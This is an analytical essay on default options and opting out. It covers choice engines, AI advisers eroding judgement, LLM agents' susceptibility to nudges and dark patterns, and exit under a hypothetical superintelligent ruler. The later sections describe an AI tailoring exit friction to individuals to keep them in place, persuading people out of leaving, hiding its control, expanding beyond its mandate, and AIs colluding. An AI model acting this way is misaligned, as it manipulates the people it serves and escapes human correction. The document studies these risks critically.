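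When people join by doing nothing, the effort of joining, *e*, is zero. Read strictly, the standard then requires leaving to take no effort, so even having to send a one-sentence request would violate it. A lawyer could instead argue that the standard doesn't apply because there is no method of joining to compare with. An employer that enrolled its staff in a pension automatically could then make them visit an office to leave without breaking any symmetry rule. Neither reading sets a workable limit for defaults that people never chose, which need one most.

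Some laws deal with hard exits by banning enrolment by default. Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. The Digital Fairness Act would stop a free trial from becoming a paid plan until the customer had received a reminder and actively accepted (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent*). But this remedy can't be applied everywhere, because in pensions it would end automatic enrolment and the extra saving that comes with it.

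The Commission considered requiring features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which users get without asking, to be off by default. It rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business models, and would give users an off switch instead. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from, and fears a repeat of the cookie banner. Even when each exit is easy, the work adds up. Someone who spends five seconds refusing tracking on each of 1,000 websites spends 83 minutes in total.

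An easy exit doesn't help people who have forgotten that they are paying. The FTC originally planned to make sellers send an annual reminder, but dropped this from its 2024 rule. The renewal reminders in the EU proposal would help these subscribers more.

The symmetry standard also doesn't cover what people lose by leaving. Joining a photo service takes a minute, and leaving ten years later may take no longer, but by then the customer has 20,000 pictures there and all her friends share theirs through it. Lawmakers have to deal with such losses separately. The GDPR's preamble does so in general terms, treating consent as freely given only if people can refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". New York's rule is narrower and bans companies from making departing customers pay to return things the company gave them for free.

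Telephone regulators in the EU and the United States went further by requiring providers to let customers keep their number when they switch. Before that, a customer might have stayed even if she could cancel with one call, because everyone she knew would have had to learn her new number.

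## AI advisers that leave the last word to the user

Rules such as number portability require companies to make leaving easier. AI might also make it easier by helping the customer. A system that knew how she uses her photo service could tell her that another would suit her better, and perhaps move her 20,000 pictures there. Most of the debate so far is about this kind of advice.

### Choice engines

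In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argues for "choice engines", which use facts about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. Someone buying a laptop might tell one that she wants to pay less than $1,200 and needs eight hours of battery life. Simple versions don't need AI, but Sunstein expects the most from those that use it.

Some engines would just list suitable options, while others would mark one "Best For You" or make it the default. In a 2024 draft of the article, Sunstein also describes a moderately paternalistic engine, which would put barriers in front of poor choices such as pension plans with high fees. These could be warnings, extra clicks or a question asking whether the worker is sure. He calls them "light patterns" because they help consumers rather than harm them, as dark patterns do. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid a bad plan or make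 it "exceedingly difficult" to choose.

Engines appeal to Sunstein because policies that treat everyone alike often help the wrong people. Calorie labels, for instance, seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle, who may only feel ashamed. An engine could leave the people with good self-control alone. It could also calculate costs that people neglect. In one study Sunstein cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Such a buyer would refuse to pay $800 extra for a car that saved $2,000 in fuel, because they would value the saving at only $320 to $780. Other research finds that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, so a good engine would have to work out which kind of buyer it was advising.

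Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, connects this to the liberal case for free choice, which John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek based largely on knowledge. Mill thought that outsiders who interfere in someone's life rely on general presumptions, which may not fit her. But an engine with her medical records, her spending and a list of her past mistakes might have better information than she does about some of her choices, which would weaken this reason for leaving her alone. Sunstein still wants her to have the final say, because people care about different things. He thinks an engine that personalises its advice and lets her refuse it can raise her welfare while preserving her autonomy and dignity.

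Sunstein also warns that choice engines may be crude, relying on little more than age and income, that they may have biases of their own, including some nobody has yet named, and that their designers may be after people's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten techniques, such as showing buyers far more expensive models first. He therefore wants consumer protection law to cover choice engines, with limits on hidden fees and on options that are plainly worse than others.

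A benevolent superintelligence might avoid all of these dangers. But in *Brave New Nudge* (Cosmos Institute, 2026), his reply to Sunstein, Brendan McCord thinks the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works, so his objection would still apply.

### Judgement that nobody exercises

Mill had another argument for free choice, which McCord thinks Sunstein neglects. He held that people's powers of judgement, like their muscles, are "improved only by being used". McCord's objection builds on this:

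1. Someone who accepts a good recommendation gets a good result without weighing the options herself.
2. Doing this once hardly matters, but doing it for every important choice over ten years leaves her judgement out of practice.
3. As her judgement weakens, the engine outperforms it by more, so she has more reason to accept the next recommendation.
4. She may still refuse anything, but she can no longer tell when she should.

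Every acceptance along the way is sensible, so she never reaches a point where she has an obvious reason to stop.

Suppose that a fraction *r* of an engine's recommendations are wrong for her. She recognises a fraction *h* of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects a fraction *f* of the good ones. If all mistakes matter equally, using her right to refuse improves her results only when

*rh* > (1 − *r*)*f*.

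If 10 of an AI adviser's 100 recommendations are wrong, and a user rejects 8 of those and 5 of the 90 good ones, her refusals correct three more mistakes than they cause. If after ten years she would reject only 3 of the wrong ones and 15 of the good ones, she would do better to accept every recommendation, even though refusing still takes one click.

By the same formula, this can happen even if her judgement does not decline. If the engine improved until only 2 recommendations in 100 were wrong, she would do better to accept everything, even with her original skill. Her right to refuse would no longer improve her results, though it could still protect her if the engine later got worse, provided she still had the judgement she had stopped using.

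This loss is part of the cost of opting out. A designer can let the resident leave with one click and put the alternatives on the same page, but she still has to be able to decide for herself. If she has lost that ability, she has to rebuild it, perhaps by choosing badly for a while. This gets harder with every year she relies on the engine, and a sludge audit that counts screens and minutes would miss the difficulty. Redesigning the exit wouldn't remove it either. The page could explain the engine's reasons, but if she can't assess them, she has to take the explanation on trust too. A rival adviser could tell her whether to leave, but she would then be relying on its judgement instead of her own.

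McCord also asks who decides what counts as a mistake. Sunstein wants engines to steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. But to do this, an engine has to classify each wish as a preference or a bias. It might treat a daughter's wish to live near her ill father as a preference, or as present bias. McCord expects that if she accepts the engine's classifications for long enough, her wishes will converge with its recommendations.

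### Agency, autonomy and delegation

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, presents the use of AI advice as a dilemma. People who do without it may face more decisions than they can handle and lose *agency*, their ability to act effectively, while people who rely on it may lose *autonomy*, their ownership of their own judgements, and end up with what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". McCord draws the same distinction and complains that Sunstein measures only agency.

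Koralus doesn't think that defaults inherently undermine autonomy, since nobody could consider every choice. Someone who has stocked her fridge with care can eat whatever she finds in it, because she would still make that choice after asking herself about her health or her time. She probably wouldn't if the fridge were full of cake and champagne. By this standard, a resident's health plan could reflect her own judgement even if she had never studied it, as long as she would keep it after considering the questions that matter to her. McCord wants her to actually consider those questions, because he values the practice she gets from doing so.

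Koralus worries more about personalised nudges than ordinary ones. If an engine shows everyone something different, people have no shared experience to complain about, which makes it harder to hold the designer to account. Sunstein can't easily avoid this objection, because his main argument for engines is that they can treat people differently.

Koralus would prefer AI that acts like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions and lets them reach answers different from the tutor's own. Such a system could still steer people by leaving questions out. Koralus's remedy is for users to own their systems and choose among competing ones. But answering questions takes time, and no resident could examine every default in her life this way.

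Defenders of choice engines can reply that people already delegate a great deal. Patients follow their doctors' advice without learning medicine, climbers follow mountain guides, and few people think either group less free for it. In *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's earlier book on personalised defaults, Doerfler recounts Sunstein's point that handing over some decisions frees up time. People also lose little practice by delegating decisions they would learn little from. Most people, for example, choose a pension only a few times and find out decades later whether they chose well.

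These replies work well for engines that cover only a few subjects. A doctor doesn't also choose a patient's home, savings and career, and the patient can ask for a second opinion. McCord is describing an engine that advises on every important choice, and a superintelligence that administered a country would come close to that. The comparison with doctors also fits advice about means better than advice about ends. A surgeon can say which operation is likely to add more years to a patient's life, but the patient decides whether the extra years are worth the pain.

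### Tests with the AI taken away

McCord cites a large field experiment as early evidence that judgement weakens. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use a chat interface much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a version that was given the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told to give hints but not answers.

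| Help during practice | Estimated practice score (out of 100) | Estimated exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chat interface | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hints but no answers | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary interface raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The students with hints did far better in practice and about as well as the first group in the exam. McCord reports both figures but leaves out the students with hints, whose results suggest that the harm depends on how the AI helps.

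An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, looks into the cause. Students using the ordinary interface most often asked it "What is the answer?", and it was right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues nonetheless conclude that students learned less mainly because they used it as a crutch, not because of its errors. Those with the ordinary interface didn't realise they had learned less, and those with hints overestimated how well they had done in the exam. If users of choice engines are similarly unaware, they won't notice that refusing is getting harder.

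*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults. Some participants worked on fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access without warning for the last three. In the better-controlled of the paper's two fraction experiments, which had 585 participants after exclusions, those who had used the AI version solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. Within the AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and skipped more problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. This last comparison is only suggestive, because participants chose how to use the AI.

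Neither experiment shows people losing a skill they already had. The students were still learning, and a session of 10 to 15 minutes can't have made adults forget fractions. The adults may have been less willing to make an effort once they had got used to quick answers. That would matter for opting out too, since leaving a default often takes persistence. But unlike a maths problem, which has a correct answer, choosing where to live depends on what a person values. McCord's argument is also about ten years of use, which nobody has yet tested.

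Other studies have found that AI can improve learning. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* reports a randomised trial in which a tutor that personalised its problems produced a gain that the researchers equate to six to nine months of schooling. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) had GPT-4 run interactive homework sessions for high school students learning English. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) concludes that AI can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it is designed not to supply answers.

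An adviser that makes people do some of the work may therefore preserve their judgement, which supports Koralus's proposal. The choice engine Sunstein describes is closer to the ordinary chat interface because it supplies the answer. Making it ask questions first would add friction to accepting a recommendation, and that friction could preserve people's ability to refuse one. It is doubtful that they would put up with it, since many of the Turkish students just asked for the answer.

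### Agents that do the leaving

An AI agent, a system that acts for its user, can also opt out for them, for instance by operating a website. Sunstein hopes that AI will reduce the effect of sludge on people's choices, and agents are the most direct way it could. The daughter with the ill father could have an agent complete her forty forms in minutes. She would still have to wait a year, because an agent can remove effort but not a delay or fee imposed by the designer. An agent that reviewed all her subscriptions every month would also find the ones she had forgotten.

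But agents are also swayed by defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery. Each had to choose between two products in six categories, and for some agents the shop had already selected one of the two. The researchers varied which product was preselected, so an agent that ignored the default would have kept it half the time. Agents kept it 92% of the time, or 86% when set to reason at length. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the effect of labelling one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. Agents chose the labelled product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

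These agents had no instructions about their users' tastes, only a request to buy food for a meal with friends. Without that information, keeping a preselected brand of pasta is harmless, and a satisfaction rating is a sensible reason to choose a brand. The experiment suggests that when a user states no preference, the agent may keep the default even though her own inertia no longer matters. It doesn't show that an agent would keep a default its user had told it to reject.

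In an earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared how agents and people play a game in which they choose a basket of prizes and can pay to see what the baskets contain. When the game offered one basket as the default, people took it 88% of the time. Several models took it 99% or 100% of the time, while two others were close to the human rate. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was often wise, and it raised the scores of both people and models. The models did worse when the game suggested a random basket at the start of a round. People chose that basket 37% of the time, and the models chose it between 62% and 99% of the time. All of these models are now old, but the newer ones in the grocery experiment were also easy to steer.

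A long cancellation process is a different obstacle from a preselected product. Its length won't deter an agent, though a misleading button might still send it the wrong way. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) measures how whole agents perform when they meet deceptive designs, and describes SusBench, a benchmark that inserts such designs into real websites and compares agents with people. Companies could respond to capable agents by demanding a phone call or proof that a human is asking. They might also add more forms if agents readily completed them, which would leave people without an agent worse off than before.

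Much also depends on who controls the agent. Koralus points out that hardly anyone would buy an agent that showed them gruesome health warnings whenever they wanted a soda, so such a personalised nudge makes sense only if someone other than the user is largely in control. A company that sells subscriptions might supply an agent that rarely suggests cancelling them.

Users have to tell even a loyal agent what they want. If the daughter tells her agent to move her to her father's town, she has made the decision to leave herself, and the agent spares her the paperwork. If her neighbour tells his agent to find whatever home is best for him, and it keeps the one the superintelligence assigned, his staying shows only that two AI systems chose the same home.

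## Opting out under a superintelligent ruler

Someone who distrusts a choice engine can close it or try a competitor's. A superintelligence that ran much of the world would also decide what the alternatives were and how people reached them. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines such a ruler, the "benevolent dictator". A single AI has ended poverty and disease and divided the Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as art, wildlife, parties and various religions. It watches everyone and punishes anyone who breaks its rules, and most people approve of this. Tegmark was mainly asking whether life there would be good. How people could refuse what such a ruler gives them has to be inferred partly from smaller cases.

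### An exit that costs almost nothing

Most obviously, a superintelligence could make leaving very easy. In Tegmark's scenario, hypersonic transport takes people between sectors quickly. The AI also teaches every child that other sectors exist and that they are free to move, so nobody stays out of ignorance. A resident can study physics for a week in the knowledge sector and spend the weekend at parties in another. That should make deciding easier too, because a bad move wastes only a weekend. The woman with the ill father could be with him the same day.

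Tegmark goes too far when he writes that anyone who suffers in this world does so by their own free choice. Procrastination can keep people where they are, no matter how fast the transport is. Some of the residents he describes also want humans to have more say in shaping their society, which no sector offers. They keep quiet because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal.

Making every option easy to reach would make harmful ones easy to reach too. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people many options and do as they asked. In *Devil's Offers*, he treats this as a youthful mistake. *Seq Rerun Devil's Offers*, a summary of the essay, gives the examples of customised drugs and an easy escape into eternal virtual reality. People who constantly received such offers would need a strong will to refuse them. But the ruler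 can make opting out easy without advertising every alternative. The system could let a resident drop her health plan with one sentence and never suggest that she try something reckless instead.

### Friction for one person at a time

A ruler that can predict who wants to leave can also decide how hard leaving will be for each person. Suppose that nine of ten residents are happy with their assigned homes, and the system gives each of them an exit procedure that takes 1 minute. The tenth would spend up to 60 minutes of her time to move, so the system gives her a procedure that takes 61, and she stays. The average exit procedure takes only 7 minutes, but nobody leaves. If all ten procedures had taken 7 minutes, she would have left and been better off by the equivalent of 53 minutes of her time.

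More generally, suppose that a fraction *p* of people would each gain *g* minutes' worth by leaving. The ruler can hold them all by making their exit one minute longer than *g* and everyone else's one minute long. The average is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p*(*g* + 1) = 1 + *pg*.

If only one person in 100 would gain 60 minutes' worth by leaving, the average falls to 1.6 minutes. The better the default suits people, the fewer of them want to leave and the easier the exit looks. An inspector who didn't want to leave could test the procedure and get through in a minute.

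The example is invented, but researchers have tested parts of it on a small scale. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people took a short quiz and could then ask to see an AI model's answers to further questions. Those who did worse than the model on a topic had to read a comparison of their accuracy with the model's and then click again. This extra step wasn't meant to trap anyone, but quiz results determined who faced it. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), an AI adviser that sometimes withholds advice can make confident users more receptive and others less so, and a test on a mixed group may then show no effect.

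A ruler might not need friction to keep people from opting out. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave people a recommendation with supporting evidence, and in some cases tailored its arguments to their circumstances. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%. The researchers detected no change in how people rated the AI's intelligence, trustworthiness or likeability. A superintelligence could presumably be much more persuasive, and a resident it had talked out of leaving might think no worse of it.

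A benevolent ruler could have a good reason to treat people differently. If it foresaw that one resident was about to make an impulsive and irreversible decision, a delay for her alone would protect her without burdening anyone else. Like any waiting period, the delay should depend on how likely and how bad a mistake would be. If it depends instead on how much she wants to leave, it works like the 61-minute procedure. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind of delay the ruler was imposing, especially if it regarded wanting to leave as a mistake.

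One remedy is to stop the ruler from tailoring the opt-out process to each person. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky starts from the principle that courts should follow precedent, which lets people predict the law and plan around it. He suggests that the least harmful help from a superintelligence might be a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own ends. He writes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they understand that it doesn't adapt to individuals.

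A published exit procedure that was the same for everybody would fit Yudkowsky's proposal, though he isn't writing about opt-outs. It would rule out the 61-minute trap, targeted delays, and any extra help for people who find the procedure hard. A reader of the essay objected that rules good enough to improve the world might be too complicated for people to follow. That is a real problem for a whole legal system, but much less so for a procedure for leaving a health plan.

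### Whether a predicted choice is one's own

A more basic doubt is whether a resident has anything left to decide if the ruler already knows that she will ask to leave. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a future in which everything goes well and nobody needs human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". In that world, a resident has no practical reason to choose her own health plan, because the system would choose a better one.

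The forum post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), written partly in reaction to Bostrom's interviews about the book, argues that making one's own decisions is an exception. People still decide what to do even though everything they do obeys the laws of physics, and they would still decide if a superintelligence foresaw their decisions. If it showed someone a proof of what she was about to do, she could do something else and make the proof wrong.

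A later post on the same theme, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), tries to define which decisions are a person's own by comparing her to a computer program. A machine that doesn't follow a program is no longer running it. Likewise, a process that settles matters for her without consulting how she would decide isn't following her decisions. People are more easily changed than programs, so the post considers all the possible histories of her life and excludes those in which something rewrites her mind. Her decisions across the remaining histories, some of which contain no superintelligence, together set the standard for what she would legitimately choose.

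Readers of the 2024 post replied that they were worried about control, not prediction. They argued that a superintelligence could control the circumstances in which people decide, so that they always decide what it wants. One reader compared this to boiling a kettle, where the person who lights the gas controls the result without directing individual water molecules. The author answered that someone under extreme manipulation is no longer really present, so the decision isn't hers. Another reader asked why that wouldn't also apply to a cult member, who still chooses to obey and could stop.

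The posts are right that foresight alone takes nothing from a resident. If the system predicts that she will leave, but would have predicted that she would stay had she wanted to, her wishes still decide the outcome. But the 61-minute procedure works by changing only what she faces, without rewriting her mind. The 2024 discussion mentions limits on which influences may reach a person but doesn't specify them, so we can't use it to judge whether staying under those conditions is her own decision. A reply to the 2025 post also raises the loss of judgement, since people who always defer may never learn to control their short-term urges.

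Exits are useful even though the argument, taken literally, might seem to make them unnecessary. The ruler could work out what each resident would choose and assign it to her, but only the ruler could examine her hypothetical lives. If it got her wrong, she would need an actual exit to correct the mistake.

An exit also has to affect the outcome. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000, predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, and gives him $250. If he had done nothing, the AI would have given him the whole million, so his work didn't affect how much he ended up with, even though he earned nearly all of it. An AI that gave him a million at the start, whatever he did, would help him more and control his future less, because everything he earned would add to his total.

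The same could happen to someone who opts out. Suppose a resident turns down her assigned job for a harder one, and the system quietly arranges her new life so that she ends up as successful and happy as it had planned. Leaving took no effort, but it changed much less than she thinks. She would have more control if leaving took an hour and altered her future. Yudkowsky insists that people can want to steer their lives, not merely believe that they do. That is an objection to the "protector god", another of Tegmark's scenarios, summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). This AI preserves people's feeling of control over their destiny and hides so well that many doubt it exists, and people who don't believe in it can't opt out of its rule.

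### What people lose by leaving

Like Marta, people lose more by leaving the better their ruler makes their lives, and a ruler that could cure every disease would make the loss very large. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) adds that such a system could relieve people of the fatigue of making decisions, and they would lose that relief too. But the total loss is a poor measure of how freely someone can leave, because the ruler isn't equally responsible for all of it. It helps to separate three kinds of loss:

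- *imposed* losses, which the ruler causes, such as a fine or a ban on returning;
- *withheld* help, which the ruler could easily go on giving to people who leave, but doesn't;
- *unavoidable* losses, which it couldn't prevent without wronging someone else or defeating the purpose of leaving.

Under Brian Barry's division of exit costs, a group may keep its benefits for members, which is reasonable for a club whose services cost its members money. But a cure that a superintelligence has already discovered works just as well on people who have left, and providing it to them takes very few extra resources. The superintelligence would therefore need a justification for withholding the cure that a club doesn't need for denying its services to former members.

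Suppose life under the ruler is worth 100 to a resident, and life after leaving is worth 40. Of the 60 she would lose, 5 is a penalty, 40 is medicine that the ruler stops providing, and 15 is the daily company of friends who stay. If the ruler's medicine improves until life inside is worth 130, she would lose 90 by leaving, even though the ruler's only change was to improve its medicine. If the ruler dropped the penalty and kept treating her after she left, she would lose only the 15 from her friends' company, both before and after the improvement. So a ruler can keep making its defaults better without making them harder to leave, as long as the people who leave share in the improvements.

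It isn't always easy to tell whether a loss is unavoidable or imposed by the AI. In Tegmark's scenario, two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. The AI lets them choose between prison and leaving the sector forever, in which case they will never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. Losing friends is usually unavoidable, since nobody can make people keep in touch. But here the AI imposes the loss, because it enforces the separation and could let the friends meet somewhere else.

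In another of Tegmark's scenarios, many competing AIs respect property rights, and some zones allow only humans to own land. He suggests that even people who firmly reject the machines' technology might sell the AIs their land to save an ill child. The AIs have imposed nothing on the parents, who would be as badly off if the machines didn't exist. Yet if the AIs could supply the cure for almost nothing, they are using the child's illness to get humans out of the zone.

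Some help has to stop when people leave. A resident who moves away to avoid being watched by AI can't keep a treatment that depends on an AI monitoring her heart. A superintelligence would also have limited supplies of some things. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that it could give humanity an excellent life using very few resources, but that matter and the computing people can do with it would stay scarce. Refusing someone a private planet would therefore be much easier to defend than refusing her a vaccine.

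### Nowhere outside

People who leave an employer or a church still live in a society that neither institution controls. If a superintelligence ran the whole world, there would be nowhere outside its control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that if humanity survives at all, it will live under superintelligent governance, whether AIs seized power or people succeeded in building ones that share human interests. According to the post, this isn't coercion in itself, because a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims. In contrast, *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* argues that creating superintelligent agents, even well-meaning ones, would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe because of its effect on human autonomy.

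Tegmark observes that people are free to leave some hierarchies, such as most companies, while cults strongly discourage leaving and North Korea's citizens cannot leave. In his benevolent dictatorship, people can change sectors as they might change jobs, but they cannot leave the AI's rule because the same AI runs every sector. Even in the Libertarian Sector, which has no local rules, the AI enforces its universal ban on harming others, making weapons and trying to create a rival superintelligence.

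The ban on rivals may well be wise, since a second superintelligence could be dangerous, but it also prevents any alternative to the ruler from ever developing. On Otsuka's archipelago, where anyone could quickly sail to another society, a bad ruler would lose its subjects to better ones. A single superintelligence faces no such pressure. If it let every sector get slightly worse each year, residents would never gain by moving, and no one could detect the decline from the number of people changing sectors. Choosing between sectors would still matter a good deal to residents, but we couldn't infer from their choices whether they accepted the ruler.

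A superintelligence could try to leave people somewhere to live outside its control. The closest of Tegmark's scenarios is the "gatekeeper", which, as Conn explains, interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. People under a gatekeeper would escape nearly all of its defaults, but their technology would be permanently limited. A ruler with wider duties could reserve some territory on similar terms. Its promise to stay out would then matter more than how hard it was to move there, because people who had moved would have nowhere else to go if the ruler broke that promise.

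### Leaving by permission

If the ruler can close an exit whenever it likes, people can use that exit only because the ruler lets them. This is the republican worry about domination, and a long record of good behaviour doesn't remove it. If a system has granted every request to leave for thirty years, residents have good evidence that it wants to grant them, but no evidence that anyone could make it keep granting them if it changed its mind.

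Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more limited ruler than Tegmark's. Its authority covers a specified field, such as checking that countries keep to treaties. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve its role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to carry out its mandate. Even so, he argues that a formal override is not enough if people can't use it in practice.

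His comparison with central banks explains why. Central bankers know far more about monetary policy than most politicians, but legislators can still check whether the bank has met its inflation target, question its officials and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a superintelligence, all three could fail together, because each requires people to judge for themselves how well the system is doing.

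Rost describes three ways a superintelligent ruler's authority could spread. Legislatures may give it new policy areas because it did well with the old ones. It may exceed its mandate in a crisis, and people may approve afterwards because the intervention worked. And because most problems overlap, it can always find a reason to coordinate one more area. The first way is entirely democratic, and each transfer might be sensible. But after several such transfers, a resident who could once have switched to a health plan run by her town might find that the superintelligence runs that plan too.

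Rulers have sometimes given up power voluntarily. Rost cites Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC and who resigned after dealing with the emergency in sixteen days. But the people around Cincinnatus expected him to resign and could have made him suffer if he hadn't. A superintelligence might be beyond that kind of pressure. Rost leaves open the possibility that it could still decide that keeping people's trust helps it govern. People's ability to opt out would then be safe for as long as the superintelligence continued to believe this.

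The option to opt out is worth less today if the ruler might remove it later. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the ruler will permanently remove it. The chance that it lasts fifty years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. Someone who accepts a default at twenty because she expects to be able to leave later therefore has about a 39% chance of losing that option by seventy. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows how to estimate the real one.

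People might also lose the ability to opt out gradually. *On visions of a good future for humanity* suggests that an AI might at first leave people free to decide matters it cared little about, and narrow that freedom later. If so, the fact that opting out was easy early on would be weak evidence that it would stay easy. For example, a resident might change her ringtone and her health plan many times before discovering that she could not move.

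People would be more secure if the ruler weren't the only one who controlled whether they could opt out. Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AIs that check one another, and courts able to enforce the limits of each AI's authority. An independent supply of food, medicine and housing would help too. None of this is a guarantee, since the AIs might collude, and people might not understand the AIs' disputes well enough to notice.

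### Defaults that nobody can leave alone

A resident can turn down a home without affecting her neighbour's, but if a superintelligence managed the weather, the courts or the size of the population, everyone in a region would have to live with the same result. Suppose 1,000 people share a valley and 400 of them would like it drier. Even if those 400 could object by saying a single word, they would still get the same rain as everyone else. They could leave, but they would have to give up everything they liked about the valley.

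A ruler can sometimes divide a collective default into smaller ones. Tegmark's sectors do this with moral and religious rules, so that people with incompatible values can each live under their own. This only partly works, because many residents are outraged by what goes on in other sectors and worry that their children will move there. Some matters can't be divided at all. The AI's population control applies in every sector, and groups who want as many children as they like resent it.

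Leaving can also harm the people who stay. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) discusses data trusts, organisations that pool their members' data and bargain on their behalf. A trust becomes more valuable as more people join, so a member who leaves loses bargaining power and social connections, and if many leave, the trust becomes less useful to everyone who remains. The paper acknowledges that this limits exit. It draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that good governance needs both exit and *voice*, people's ability to complain and change things from within.

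People subject to a collective default have to rely mostly on voice. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes this case for AI in cities, where residents can't easily opt out of shared infrastructure. It proposes rights that guarantee everyone a minimum standard of treatment by the system, and that give communities the authority to contest, revise and even decommission it. With those rights, the 400 people in the valley could at least make the system reconsider the rain and refuse a policy that ruined their houses, though they might still lose the vote.

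Rost points out that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better. They may do so even if a superintelligence answers, correctly, that it already knows what everyone wants and has found the fairest compromise. Voice also depends on people still having their own views to express. *When Autonomy Breaks* warns that citizens who have given up their autonomy can't vote freely.

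Silence about a collective default is especially hard to interpret. Someone who says nothing about her health plan has chosen not to make a change that was available to her, but if she says nothing about population control, she may agree with it or think that one more objection would achieve nothing. In Tegmark's scenario, she might also be afraid, like the residents who keep their wishes for more freedom to themselves.

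## How to test whether acceptance of a default is real

Counting how many people leave a default is the simplest way to check whether they accept it, but a low count can also mean that leaving is hard. In the country where leaving took forty forms and a year, only 2 residents in 100 rejected their assigned home. The ruler could present the other 98 as satisfied, although many of them wanted to go.

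### Choosing the default that fewest people leave

Sunstein and Thaler nonetheless give low opt-out rates an important role. When a planner can't measure people's welfare directly, one of their rules of thumb is to pick the default that the fewest people reject. Suppose that 10% of drivers opt out when the law presumes they will donate their organs, and 30% opt in when it presumes they won't. Sunstein and Thaler would then lean toward presuming donation, if only because more people are satisfied enough with that rule not to opt out. But they say that the low opt-out rate from automatic pension enrolment supports, but doesn't prove, the claim that enrolment helps workers.

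Economists have since worked out when the rule gives the right answer. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, show that as the cost of opting out shrinks toward zero, the default that fewest people leave converges on the one that is best for people overall, provided that:

- what people want, and how much they mind not getting it, is unrelated to how hard they find opting out or how much they exaggerate the difficulty;
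- they don't exaggerate the difficulty more than about threefold;
- the designer agrees with them about what is good for them.

If opting out takes a lot of effort, choosing the default with the fewest opt-outs can favour one that nobody wants. Suppose half of a company's workers want to save 4% of their pay and half want to save 12%. Opting out takes effort worth £100 to each worker, and a savings rate four points from her ideal leaves her £90 worse off. If the default is 8%, nobody opts out and everybody loses £90. If it is 4%, half the workers opt out and lose £100 each while the rest lose nothing, so the average loss is only £50. In simulations, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find the same problem when people's wishes cluster around two points and most people stay with the default.

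The threefold limit comes from comparing what people save by staying with what they lose. If opting out costs £60 and workers judge that correctly, they stay whenever the default is worth up to £60 less to them than their ideal. In the model, those who stay lose about a third of that maximum on average, or £20, to avoid the £60 cost. If they exaggerate the cost fourfold, they accept losses of up to £240 and lose £80 on average to avoid the same £60. Staying then does more harm than good, and the best default is one that drives as many people as possible to choose for themselves. For a short list of options, such as a few health plans, the limit disappears when opting out is cheap enough, because nearly everyone who stays has the plan they wanted.

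The condition about who finds opting out hard may often not hold. In one simulation, the workers who wanted to save the most also faced the highest opt-out costs. The rule gave too much weight to the workers who could leave easily, so it set the default too low. A ruler that followed this rule would tend to neglect residents who struggle with forms.

The 2020 version of the paper argued for the rule more generally, and the 2024 revision describes more of the exceptions. Both versions assume that people know what they want and that the effort is in acting on it. The Afghan savings experiment suggests that deciding is often harder than acting.

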